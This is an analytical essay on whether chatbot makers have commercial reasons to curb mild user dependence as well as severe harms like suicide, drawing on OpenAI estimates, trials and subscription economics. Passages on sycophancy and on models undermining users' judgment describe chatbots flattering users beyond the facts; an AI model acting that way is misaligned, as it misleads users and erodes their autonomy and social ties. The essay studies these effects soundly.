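# Commercial incentives to prevent severe chatbot harms while tolerating mild user dependence

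## The claim and the incentives behind it

Hundreds of millions of people use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Their makers face criticism over two kinds of harm. A small number of users have killed themselves or lost touch with reality after long exchanges with a chatbot, and some of the families have gone to court. Other users, probably far more of them, depend on chatbots more than they would like. Critics claim that companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent the deaths but little or no commercial reason to reduce dependence, because dependent users tend to keep paying.

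Ruth and Owen are hypothetical users of the same chatbot. Ruth has stopped sleeping and going to work, and one night she types out a plan to kill herself. Owen is in good health. He asks the chatbot what to cook, how to word a message to his sister and whether to accept an invitation, and lately he feels uneasy deciding anything without it. If the chatbot handles Ruth badly, she may die, her family may sue, and a reporter will have a name, a date and a transcript. Owen's case gives a reporter nothing to write about. He likes the answers and renews his subscription, and any loss of his ability to make his own decisions is too gradual for him or anyone else to notice.

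The company clearly has reason to help Ruth, but it is less clear whether it has any reason to help Owen. People like Owen do seem to exist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a banking event in July 2025 that some young people say they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything, according to TechRadar. Two months earlier, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that young users "don't really make life decisions" without asking it. These are an executive's anecdotes, and they don't show how many users are like Owen.

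### Dependence and heavy use

Owen shows mild dependence, which here means using a chatbot more than one would choose on reflection, or relying on it in place of one's own effort or other people, without a crisis or a clinical disorder. Ruth is at risk of a headline harm, a rare and severe outcome, such as a suicide or a psychotic episode, that reporters can tie to a named person. The few users who suffer severe harm are the tail of the distribution, and the many who suffer slight harm or none are the bulk. We can compare the two groups by their burden of harm, which is the number of people affected at each level of severity multiplied by that severity, summed over all levels. A slight harm can add up to a large burden if enough people suffer it, but whether mild dependence does so depends on how common it is and how much it hurts.

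Heavy use alone is not a sign of dependence. A programmer who has Claude write code all day may spend far more time with a chatbot than Owen does and have nothing to regret. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", and gives the example of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The same answer might be a disservice to someone who had said they wanted to improve. Altman made a similar distinction in an August 2025 post. According to *OpenAI's Altman admits the way people might use ChatGPT makes him "uneasy"* (Galbraith, 2025), he didn't object to people relying on ChatGPT a lot if they got good advice, but he did object if they felt better after talking to it while unknowingly drifting away from their long-term well-being, or if they wanted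 to use it less and felt they couldn't.

Researchers use the same words in other ways, which makes their findings easy to misread. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), a study of software engineers, uses *dependence* neutrally for any functional, repeated use and *addiction* for compulsive use that continues despite bad consequences. Mild dependence as defined above falls somewhere between the two. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), *reliance* concerns whether a person rightly accepts or rejects a given answer, while *problematic use* concerns whether the person can regulate their use at all. Owen could get a sensible answer every time and still show problematic use. OpenAI's term *emotional reliance* covers signs of attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, so it excludes most of what Owen does.

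There is also no agreed point at which ordinary use becomes a problem. Overreliance on factual advice is fairly simple to identify, because it means accepting a wrong answer. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) notes that emotional engagement has no equivalent test, and places the threshold where use becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy, regardless of hours spent. Questionnaires do not settle this either, since *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that existing scales of AI dependence matched poorly with what young adults reported about their own dependence.

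Another difficulty with the test of reflection is that a person's answer depends on what else is available. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One of them talked her feelings through with a chatbot but wished she had a person to talk to. She might well endorse her use given her actual options but would not if she had better ones, so what looks like overuse from outside can be the best option a person has.

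### When a fix pays

Suppose that a company could remove one particular harm, *k*, from its product. Let *N* be the number of users affected, *p* the legal and reputational cost that the company expects per affected user, *m* the profit per user that it would lose through the fix, and *c* the cost of building and running the fix. The company gains by acting when

*N*(*p* − *m*) > *c*.

The legal part of *p* is the company's expected liability, meaning the probability that the harm leads to a successful claim multiplied by what the company would then pay. The rest is the business it would lose through bad publicity. Now let *h* be the harm that each affected user suffers, in money terms, and *b* the value per user that the fix would take away from users and the company together. Society gains when

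*N*(*h* − *b*) > *c*.

Harm to the user, *h*, is not a term in the company's inequality. It affects the company's finances only to the extent that courts, customers, regulators and journalists turn it into *p*.

The figures below are fictitious, and serve only to show how the two calculations can come apart.

| | Severe harm | Mild dependence | Mild dependence, lower harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users affected (*N*) | 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
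| Harm per user (*h*) | $50,000 | $100 | $40 |
| Company's expected cost per user (*p*) | $50,000 | $1 | $1 |
| Profit lost per user (*m*) | about $0 | $30 | $30 |
| Value lost per user (*b*) | about $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Cost of the fix (*c*) | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Company's result if it acts | +$4m | −$3.9m | −$3.9m |
| Society's result if it acts | +$4m | +$5m | −$1m |

In the severe case, the company expects to pay for the full harm, so its interests align with society's. A reader who thinks $50,000 is far too little for people in Ruth's position can raise *h*. However high it goes, society's gain will grow but the company's will stay at $4m, because the company's calculation includes only *p*.

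In the mild case the total harm is $10m, twice that of the severe case, and the company expects to bear one cent of each dollar of it. Fixing the problem would save the company $100,000 in expected costs, but it would lose $3m in profit and spend $1m on the fix. Even if the fix cost nothing, the company would lose $2.9m, because each user it helped would bring in $30 less and save it only $1 in expected costs. With the $1m cost included, the company would come out ahead only if *p* rose above $40 or *m* fell below zero.

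The last column lowers the harm of mild dependence from $100 to $40 per user and changes nothing else. The fix then takes away as much value as it adds ($30 of the company's profit and $10 of convenience to the user), so the money spent on it is wasted. Leaving Owen alone is the right decision in this case, even if the company reached it for selfish reasons. The right decision changes at some value of *h* between $40 and $100, and nobody currently measures mild dependence with anything like that precision.

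The calculations also assume that the fix removes all of the harm. If it removed only half, with the same losses of money, profit and convenience, society would still gain $1.5m in the severe case. In the mild case, with *h* back at $100, society would gain nothing, so the fix would have to remove more than half of the harm to be worthwhile.

### Competing explanations

The critics argue that companies neglect the bulk because doing so is profitable. In the notation above, they think *m* is large and *p* is tiny. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that friendliness drives engagement and revenue for chatbots, as it does on social media. Vecchione and colleagues argue that safety measures come into play most clearly when distress becomes acute or a company faces legal or reputational risk, which they call a "liability-first approach to care". Their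 evidence comes from a small, self-selected group of users, so it describes how the products feel from outside but cannot show how a company sets its budget.

Some of the companies' own language fits the argument, though stated aims are weak evidence about spending. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, listed among its aims preventing "serious harm" and protecting the company "from legal and reputational harm". Those two aims cover Ruth's case well but barely cover Owen's. However, the same document also ruled out using the models to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including human agency.

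*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations scored by an AI judge. Emotional support was a common strength, while support for users' learning and skills was the weakest area. In tests of that area, models showed the desirable behaviours 45.9% of the time and avoided the undesirable ones only 16.3% of the time, compared with 68.7% and 53.1% across the whole benchmark. These results are roughly what one would expect if companies had worked hardest on conversations that can go wrong in public, or if they had trained models to give answers because most users want those rather than lessons.

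A defender of the companies could accept every figure in the table and still think they have their priorities right. Death is irreversible and indisputably harmful, and even a partly effective way to prevent it is worth having. Some people would add that no number of small inconveniences adds up to a death, and would reject summing the burdens at all. It is also easier to know how to respond to severe cases. In the August 2025 post, Altman wrote that the right response is "pretty clear" when a user cannot tell reality from fiction, but that the concerns that worried him most were "more subtle", PC Gamer reported.

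Respect for users' choices supports the same conclusion. In that post, Altman said that OpenAI would generally "treat adult users like adults", though this would sometimes mean pushing back; TechRadar's *Sam Altman is 'uneasy' about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes both points. In a passage of the revised Model Spec reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against both a model that aims at immediate approval and one that privately decides what a person "really" wants. Vecchione and colleagues' interviewees valued cheap, immediate and non-judgmental support, and a clumsy limit on long conversations would take it from them. Such losses raise *b* in the inequality.

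These are good reasons to attend to Ruth before Owen, but weaker reasons never to attend to Owen. A company with the resources of OpenAI or Google can afford two projects of this size at once, and the second project is still worth $5m to society in the middle column of the table.

The companies themselves are more hopeful, arguing that long-run trust gives them reason to reduce both harms. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI told users "Our goals are aligned with yours", reasoning that people will keep subscribing if the product really helps them. This implies that *m* is negative, because a fix would keep users who would otherwise feel worse off and eventually leave. With the other invented figures unchanged, the company would profit from helping Owen once the fix earned it more than $9 per user in extra business. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*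 similarly argues that people will not use a technology unless they feel safe with it, and that a visible commitment to their welfare may win customers.

But this mechanism works only if users notice the harm. People do notice the examples in that second argument, which are bullying, harassment and self-harm, but Owen feels perfectly safe. Altman described the bad case as people who think that they feel better and do not know that they are losing out. Such people have no reason to cancel. OpenAI says that it does not judge success by time spent, but that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Owen returns daily, so he counts as a success by this kind of measure, which the industry calls retention, whether or not he would endorse his habit on reflection.

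None of this establishes what anyone at these companies intends. Psychiatric Times (2025) carried the claim that the highest priority in all programming of chatbots "has been to maximize user engagement", but that is a claim about motives, which no inequality can support. A company may have a financial reason to leave a harm alone without wanting the harm or even knowing about it. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) reports that AI companies rarely define addiction in measurable terms or monitor it on their platforms.

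Companies also sometimes act where a simple calculation of commercial incentives suggests they would not. OpenAI added reminders to take a break during long sessions in August 2025. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model was undermining users' judgment, a harm that seldom leads to a lawsuit. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman's underrated AI fear*, Altman has since named "cognitive atrophy" as a risk that gets too little attention. The article also noted that OpenAI's business consists of persuading people to rely on ChatGPT for more of their work and decisions.

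Vecchione and colleagues separate features that companies choose, such as a warm and human-like manner, from tendencies that may emerge in training without anyone choosing them. Their main example of such a tendency is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user more than the facts warrant. In both cases, they would set intent aside and ask whether a company could foresee the effect on vulnerable users and whether it let the gain in engagement outweigh the risk.

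## How harm from chatbots is spread across users

The table in the previous section used invented user numbers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives real estimates of how many people are in Ruth's position. OpenAI published no matching count of people like Owen. The evidence about them comes from trials and surveys that mostly measured something else, such as loneliness.

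### OpenAI's estimates of severe distress

OpenAI estimated the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of each of three problems in their conversations. The head counts below assume 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
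| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one of these signs, so the total is between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people a week.

These numbers are rough, mainly because rare events are hard to count. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and that a detection system finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.15% of users, and almost half of those would be false alarms. If the false alarm rate doubled, the flagged share would rise to 0.22% without any change in the users. OpenAI acknowledges this problem. It accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

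The estimates measure how many vulnerable people a bad answer from ChatGPT could reach, not how much harm ChatGPT causes. In any group of 800 million people, some are psychotic or suicidal in a given week, and most of them would be even without a chatbot.

OpenAI published the estimates together with the results of an update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company released the update on October 3 and compared it with the August 15 version. An automated test measured how often each version's answers complied with OpenAI's rules. Clinicians separately compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, and OpenAI estimated how much less often bad answers occurred in real use.

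| Category | Compliant answers in automated test, before and after | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Fall in bad answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% to 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 42% | about 80% |

OpenAI wrote the rules and ran the tests behind this apparently large improvement. It also chose conversations that it expected to go badly, so the "before" scores don't describe a typical conversation. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All of these scores measure the model's answers, not what happened to users afterwards.

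Later tests by outsiders support the general direction. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 variants of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models did much better when the crisis was obvious, but they still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. ChatGPT's audience has also grown, to more than a billion people a week according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). At the earlier shares, a billion users would include 700,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million in each of the other two groups, though there is no particular reason to expect the shares to have stayed the same.

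OpenAI's third category, emotional reliance, leaves out most of what Owen does. Someone who has given up friends for a chatbot is in serious trouble, and their situation is closer to Ruth's than to Owen's. The three categories together cover at most 0.37% of weekly users, assuming no one falls into more than one. Owen is among the remaining users, as is the programmer who has nothing to regret, and OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between them.

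OpenAI wrote in its announcement of MentalHealthBench, a test built around realistic mental health conversations, that most evaluations in this area had focused on emergencies. The new test extends to everyday stress and difficult relationships, but it grades answers, not how much people rely on them.

### What the 2025 studies found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran two linked studies of ordinary ChatGPT use. The first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues such as pet names, affection and requests for support. It focused on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, and compared a random sample of them with "power users", who had ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day.

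Emotional use turned out to be very unevenly spread, even among the power users. The researchers looked closely at about 6,000 of them, and on most of the classifiers the typical person triggered a cue in fewer than 1% of conversations or never. In the top tenth the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. A survey with 4,076 responses pointed the same way, since only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. (People chose whether to answer the survey, so it may not represent users in general.)

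This is evidence against a large group of mildly affected users, at least for emotional attachment. But the classifiers are designed to detect emotion, so none of them is triggered when Owen asks what to cook for the fourth time this week.

The second study was a randomised trial, described in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

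The differences between the randomly assigned groups were tiny. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely than those who used text (regression coefficients of −0.03 and −0.04, on a scale from 1 to 4) and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (−0.07 and −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones (0.03) but slightly less dependent (−0.06). Fang and colleagues adjusted these results for time spent with the chatbot. The assignment itself had changed that time, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the engaging voice, so the results don't exactly measure the effects of the assignment.

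More worryingly, people who spent longer with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on both emotional dependence and problematic use. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign people to long or short use. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which deals with part of the problem, but a bad month could still have made someone lonelier and led them to use the chatbot more.

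Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, it also cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. Loneliness and socialising fell slightly across the whole sample, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. Participants also used ChatGPT only briefly, for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes.

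*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measure closer to Owen's case, which is whether the same 981 people preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI at the start and end of the study. Among those assigned personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. The corresponding changes were 5.4% and 9.5% with open-ended topics, and negligible with impersonal topics.

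Shi and colleagues argue that people drift into relying on a chatbot for emotional support without deciding to. Someone asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who will receive it, gets a warm reply and comes back the next time something goes wrong. The open-ended group is a better test of this account than the personal group, which the researchers had told to discuss personal matters. Topics were randomly assigned, so the difference between groups is stronger evidence than the correlation with time.

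It is less clear that the change harmed anyone. These are stated preferences, which may not match what people do. Fang and colleagues also found that the group that moved furthest towards AI was slightly less emotionally dependent than the open-ended group. A person can come to like discussing problems with a chatbot without feeling distressed when it is unavailable. Whether that does harm depends largely on what happens to the person's friendships, and 28 days is a short time for a friendship to end.

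### Newer trials

Two 2026 trials looked at people's social lives more directly. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,075 people in total. In the longest, 1,364 American adults either had no chatbot or held twelve conversations over three weeks with one of three versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral one, or one that challenged them.

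People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The effect size was 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. The gap between their inclination to ask the AI for advice and their inclination to ask friends and family was also 0.37 points smaller (effect size 0.19). They spent no less time with other people, and the researchers found no difference in mood. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them (effect size 0.18), and to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (effect size 0.26).

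Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can affect "even the median user", because the effects were no stronger in people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. They add that small effects can matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users. This is probably the best evidence so far that chatbots affect most users. But an average fall in satisfaction of 0.19 points could mean that everyone became slightly less satisfied, or that one person in ten fell by almost two points and the rest did not change. The harm could still be concentrated in groups the researchers didn't test for. They also chose topics on which uncritical support is most likely to do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, and they compared two chatbots with each other rather than with no chatbot.

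For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, and blocked more than thirty services in the participants' browsers. Most participants (84.4%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 of a standard deviation. They also reported more social support (0.10) and more frequent contact with people in person (0.18). Some described asking relatives for recipes or thinking through ideas with colleagues, where before they would have asked an AI. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. By then the two-week group also reported feeling more competent and more autonomous (0.18 each), which neither group had shown at the end of the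 break.

Those last results are the closest match in these trials to Owen, who feels uneasy deciding what to cook. They come from the 442 people who answered the final survey. The trial as a whole also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and a two-week break paid up to $80 while a one-day break paid $5.71. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the others. Everyone who took part was willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial may well have excluded the most dependent users.

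Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or wider well-being during or after the break from AI. Daily hours of use did not predict who gained most from stopping, although the age of a participant's ChatGPT account did. The trial also removed every use of AI, including uses that people would endorse on reflection, so it measured the effect of chatbots on social life rather than the effect of mild dependence.

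Other experiments have found no effect, or a benefit. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial by the psychologists Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues with nearly 300 first-semester university students. Texting with another student made them less lonely. Chatting with an AI designed to be a very supportive friend reduced their loneliness no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal, but did not measurably worsen it.

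A review of research on companion apps, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), is more favourable. It notes that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, which may have given them an advantage. It also cites experiments in which a companion app temporarily relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger did, and a six-week study in which a wellness app improved college students' emotional and general well-being. But *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. That study is correlational, so it can't establish that companion use is the cause.

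The severity of the average case is similarly uncertain. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people form meaningful connections, with widely varying degrees of involvement, but that the evidence does not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Together, the trials suggest that chatbots change ordinary users' social lives slightly, for worse in some respects and for better in others, and that any effect on their overall well-being has so far been too small to detect.

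### The prevention paradox

A small effect on each person can add up to a large effect in total. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose observed in 1981 that many people at low risk are likely to produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. If 1,000 people each have a 10% chance of a heart attack and another 100,000 each have a 0.5% chance, we should expect 100 heart attacks in the first group and 500 in the second. A doctor who treats only the high-risk patients will miss most of the cases. Rose's observation became known as the prevention paradox. *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling* (Browne and Rockloff, 2017) explains that it is a paradox because a measure aimed at everyone may save many lives while doing almost nothing for any one person, who therefore has little reason to support it.

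Rose counted cases of a single outcome. In that form, the paradox could apply even to the harms that make headlines, if most of the suicides connected with chatbots occurred among users who had shown no obvious warning signs. The claim about Owen instead compares the total of many mild harms with a few severe ones, which requires some way of weighing a mild harm against a severe one.

Gambling researchers have tried to do this, commonly with a questionnaire that sorts gamblers into non-problem, low-risk, moderate-risk and problem groups. The labels are misleading, because a "low-risk" gambler already has a few symptoms and may be suffering some harm. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) reviews a study by Blackman and colleagues that compared each group's well-being scores with those of non-problem gamblers and multiplied the shortfall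 by the size of the group. Low-risk gamblers accounted for 46.2% of the total harm, moderate-risk gamblers for 38.5% and problem gamblers for only 15.3%. A study in the Australian state of Tasmania used a different method and put the problem gamblers' share at 17.8%.

Individual problem gamblers still suffer far more than other gamblers. In *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* (Raybould, Larkin and Tunney, 2021), a systematic review, the most severe harms occurred mostly among problem gamblers, even though most of the total harm fell on other people. Problem gamblers' share of the harm also depends on which harms are counted. It was about half when researchers in New South Wales counted only 21 moderate to severe harms.

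The psychologists Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King objected in 2017 that the paradox is too easy to confirm. Almost everyone who gambles has at some point had less spending money as a result, or regretted a bet. If each of these counts as harm, the larger group will always account for more of the total simply because it has more people. They wanted a meaningful threshold below which an experience would not count as harm. They also doubted that mild and severe harms are similar enough in kind to be added together. Delfabbro and colleagues later analysed a panel of 554 gamblers and found that each group's share of the harm depended greatly on where they set the threshold.

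Browne and Rockloff replied that they did not use a threshold. They had described typical sets of gambling symptoms to experts, gamblers and others, who judged how much each set would reduce a person's quality of life and could answer that it would not. A trivial harm then receives a weight near zero and adds little, however many people report it. They also pointed out that the World Health Organization adds mild and severe harms together in this way to compare hundreds of diseases, and that anyone who rejects the method must give up measuring the total burden of any illness. Later research gave them some support. Gamblers who reported no harms on a ten-item checklist had the same well-being as people who did not gamble, while those who reported even one were measurably worse off.

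The reply meets the demand for a threshold, but the total now depends on the weight given to the mildest cases, and a small error in that weight is multiplied by a very large number of people. Browne and Rockloff concede that stigma and the wording of the questions may have raised the mild weights, though they think the bias would have to be very large to overturn their result. They also concede that nobody had yet subtracted the benefits of gambling. Browne and colleagues add that the burden studies had not separated the effects of gambling from those of problems that often accompany it, such as alcohol abuse.

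The weights in these studies are also high. In the Australian state of Victoria, researchers used a scale on which 1 is ideal health and 0 is a life not worth living. They estimated that a problem gambler loses 0.44, a moderate-risk gambler 0.29 and a low-risk gambler 0.13, so the low-risk group needs to be only about three and a half times as large as the problem group to account for more of the total harm. Mild dependence on a chatbot doesn't cause the financial losses that gambling does, so its weight is probably much lower, and the gambling result doesn't simply carry over.

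### A break-even calculation

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 0.15% of them suffer severe harm, each losing 0.3 of a year's well-being. Those 150,000 people lose 45,000 years of well-being in total. Suppose also that 10% of users, or 10 million people, are mildly dependent. Their total loss depends on how much well-being each of them loses.

| Loss per mildly dependent user, in years of well-being | Equivalent per year | Total for the bulk | Total for the tail |
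|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 days | 100,000 | 45,000 |
| 0.0045 | 1.6 days | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 0.002 | 18 hours | 20,000 | 45,000 |

If the harm per mildly dependent user is 0.01, the bulk suffers more than twice as much in total as the tail, and if it is 0.002, less than half as much. The totals are equal at 0.0045, which is the tail's total divided by the number of mildly dependent users. Few people could say confidently whether a habit like Owen's harms him by the equivalent of four days a year or less than one.

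The break-even point depends on the other assumptions. If only 2% of users were mildly dependent, each would have to lose 0.0225 years, or about eight days, for the total mild harm to equal the total severe harm. The estimate of severe harm above also excludes deaths. Adding 1,000 deaths, at 40 lost years each, would raise that estimate to 85,000 years. With the original share of dependent users, the break-even point would then be 0.0085 years, or about three days.

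Only the harm that the chatbot causes should count, which shifts the comparison the other way, because many people in severe distress would be in it anyway. If the chatbot caused a tenth of the tail's original 45,000, the bulk would match that tenth at 0.00045, or about four hours a year. The same test applies to Owen, who may have been indecisive long before he used a chatbot.

The existing trials are too small to find an effect of this size. Suppose that well-being, on the same scale from 0 to 1, varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.15. A loss of 0.0045 is 0.03 of a standard deviation, less than a third of the change in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues could only just detect. A trial of the same design would need about eleven times as many participants, or nearly 7,000, all of them mildly dependent. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on wider well-being,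 but the bulk of users could still suffer more in total than the tail, or not suffer at all.

The most important unknown for chatbots is how much mild dependence reduces the average affected person's well-being. The number of people affected is also uncertain, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two makes the total loss off by only a factor of two. The loss per person could be 0.01 or 0.001, a tenfold difference, and it is negative for people whom the chatbot helps on balance.

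## When a dependent user is profitable

Whether a chatbot company loses money by helping someone like Owen depends largely on how it charges him. The earlier calculation was based on a loss of $30 in profit for each mildly dependent user the company helped. The real loss could be larger or smaller, or the company could even gain money, depending on what Owen costs to serve, how long he keeps paying, and whether the company earns more when he asks more questions.

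### What a subscriber is worth

Companies that sell subscriptions judge a customer by lifetime value, the total profit they expect before that customer leaves. Let *g* be the monthly margin, which is the price minus the cost of serving the subscriber. For a chatbot, most of that cost is the computing power that produces the answers. Let *r* be monthly retention, the chance that a subscriber renews. A new subscriber brings in *g* in the first month, *g* again in the second month with probability *r*, again in the third with probability *r*², and so on. The expected total is

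*g* + *gr* + *gr*² + … = *g* / (1 − *r*).

The term 1 − *r* is monthly churn, the share of subscribers who leave, so lifetime value is monthly margin divided by monthly churn. (This assumes that churn stays constant and that money next year is worth as much as money now.)

A $20 monthly subscription that costs $6 to serve has a margin of $14. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber stays for 10 months and is worth $140. If 92% renew, the average subscriber stays for 12.5 months and is worth $175, or 25% more. To get the same increase by raising the price, the company would have to charge $23.50 without losing any subscribers.

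Heavier use reduces profit under a flat fee. At $20 a month, a subscriber who costs $25 a month to serve loses the company $50 over ten months. Better retention increases the loss, to $62.50 if the same subscriber stays for 12.5 months. The most profitable subscribers are those who stay for a long time but use the service little, especially those who have forgotten to cancel and don't use it at all.

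Owen is close to an ideal customer because his questions are short and cheap to answer, and he renews his subscription. A programmer who has Claude write code all day may well be unprofitable at the same price.

Suppose a change to the chatbot encourages Owen to make small decisions himself. He asks a third fewer questions, so he costs $4 a month to serve and the margin rises to $16. If his chance of renewing stays at 92%, his lifetime value rises from $175 to $200, and the company gains $25 by helping him. If it falls to 90%, his lifetime value drops to $160, and the company loses $15. The company breaks even if his chance of renewing is about 90.9%.

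Under a flat fee, critics have to show that dependence makes people more likely to renew, not just that dependent users spend a lot of time with chatbots. OpenAI makes the opposite prediction about renewals, arguing that people keep subscribing to a product that really helps them. A company could find out which is right by trying a change that reduces dependence with a random sample of subscribers and counting renewals, but outsiders can't run that test.

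### Four ways of charging

Few chatbot companies rely on a flat fee alone. The table shows how profit from a user changes under four ways of charging. Under all four, a user who keeps coming back is worth more than one who leaves, unless serving that user costs more than they bring in.

| Way of charging | Does profit rise with use? | Does profit rise with attachment? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | No, each answer adds to costs | Only if attached users renew for longer |
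| Usage limits with paid upgrades | Yes, if heavy use leads to an upgrade | Only through upgrades and renewals |
| Advertising | Yes, if the extra ads earn more than the extra answers cost | Only if attached users return to conversations that carry ads |
| Companion app with paid extras | Yes, if the app charges by the message or item | Yes, because closeness is part of what the app sells |

Heavy use of a free chatbot costs the company money, but usage limits give heavy users a reason to subscribe. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that Americans could buy ChatGPT Go, a plan with more messages, images, file uploads and memory than the free version, for $8 a month. Suppose a Go subscriber costs $3 a month to serve and stays for ten months, yielding $50 after those costs. If 5% of free users eventually upgrade, the average free user is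 worth $2.50 in future subscriptions, minus the cost of serving them in the meantime. If asking more questions led 10% to upgrade, the figure would be $5. A limit also interrupts people who are using the chatbot more than they would like, but the company then offers to let them continue for a fee.

Most users don't pay that fee. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI counted more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026. Those subscribers are between 5% and 6% of users, not counting another 9 million people on business plans.

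Advertising lets the company earn money from the rest. OpenAI started testing ads in early 2026 with American adults on the free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads appear below the chatbot's answers, and advertisers can pay per view or per click. OpenAI doesn't show ads on more expensive plans or on accounts it identifies as belonging to people under 18. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

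OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly. The company's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put annualised ad revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at $1 billion in August. In early December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said it had reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping peak (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026).

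ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year is still less than $2 each. OpenAI suggests that advertisers start by bidding $3 to $5 a click. At $3, the average user would account for less than one click a year. An American on the Go plan pays $96 a year, so for now OpenAI gains far more by persuading someone like Owen to subscribe than by showing him more ads.

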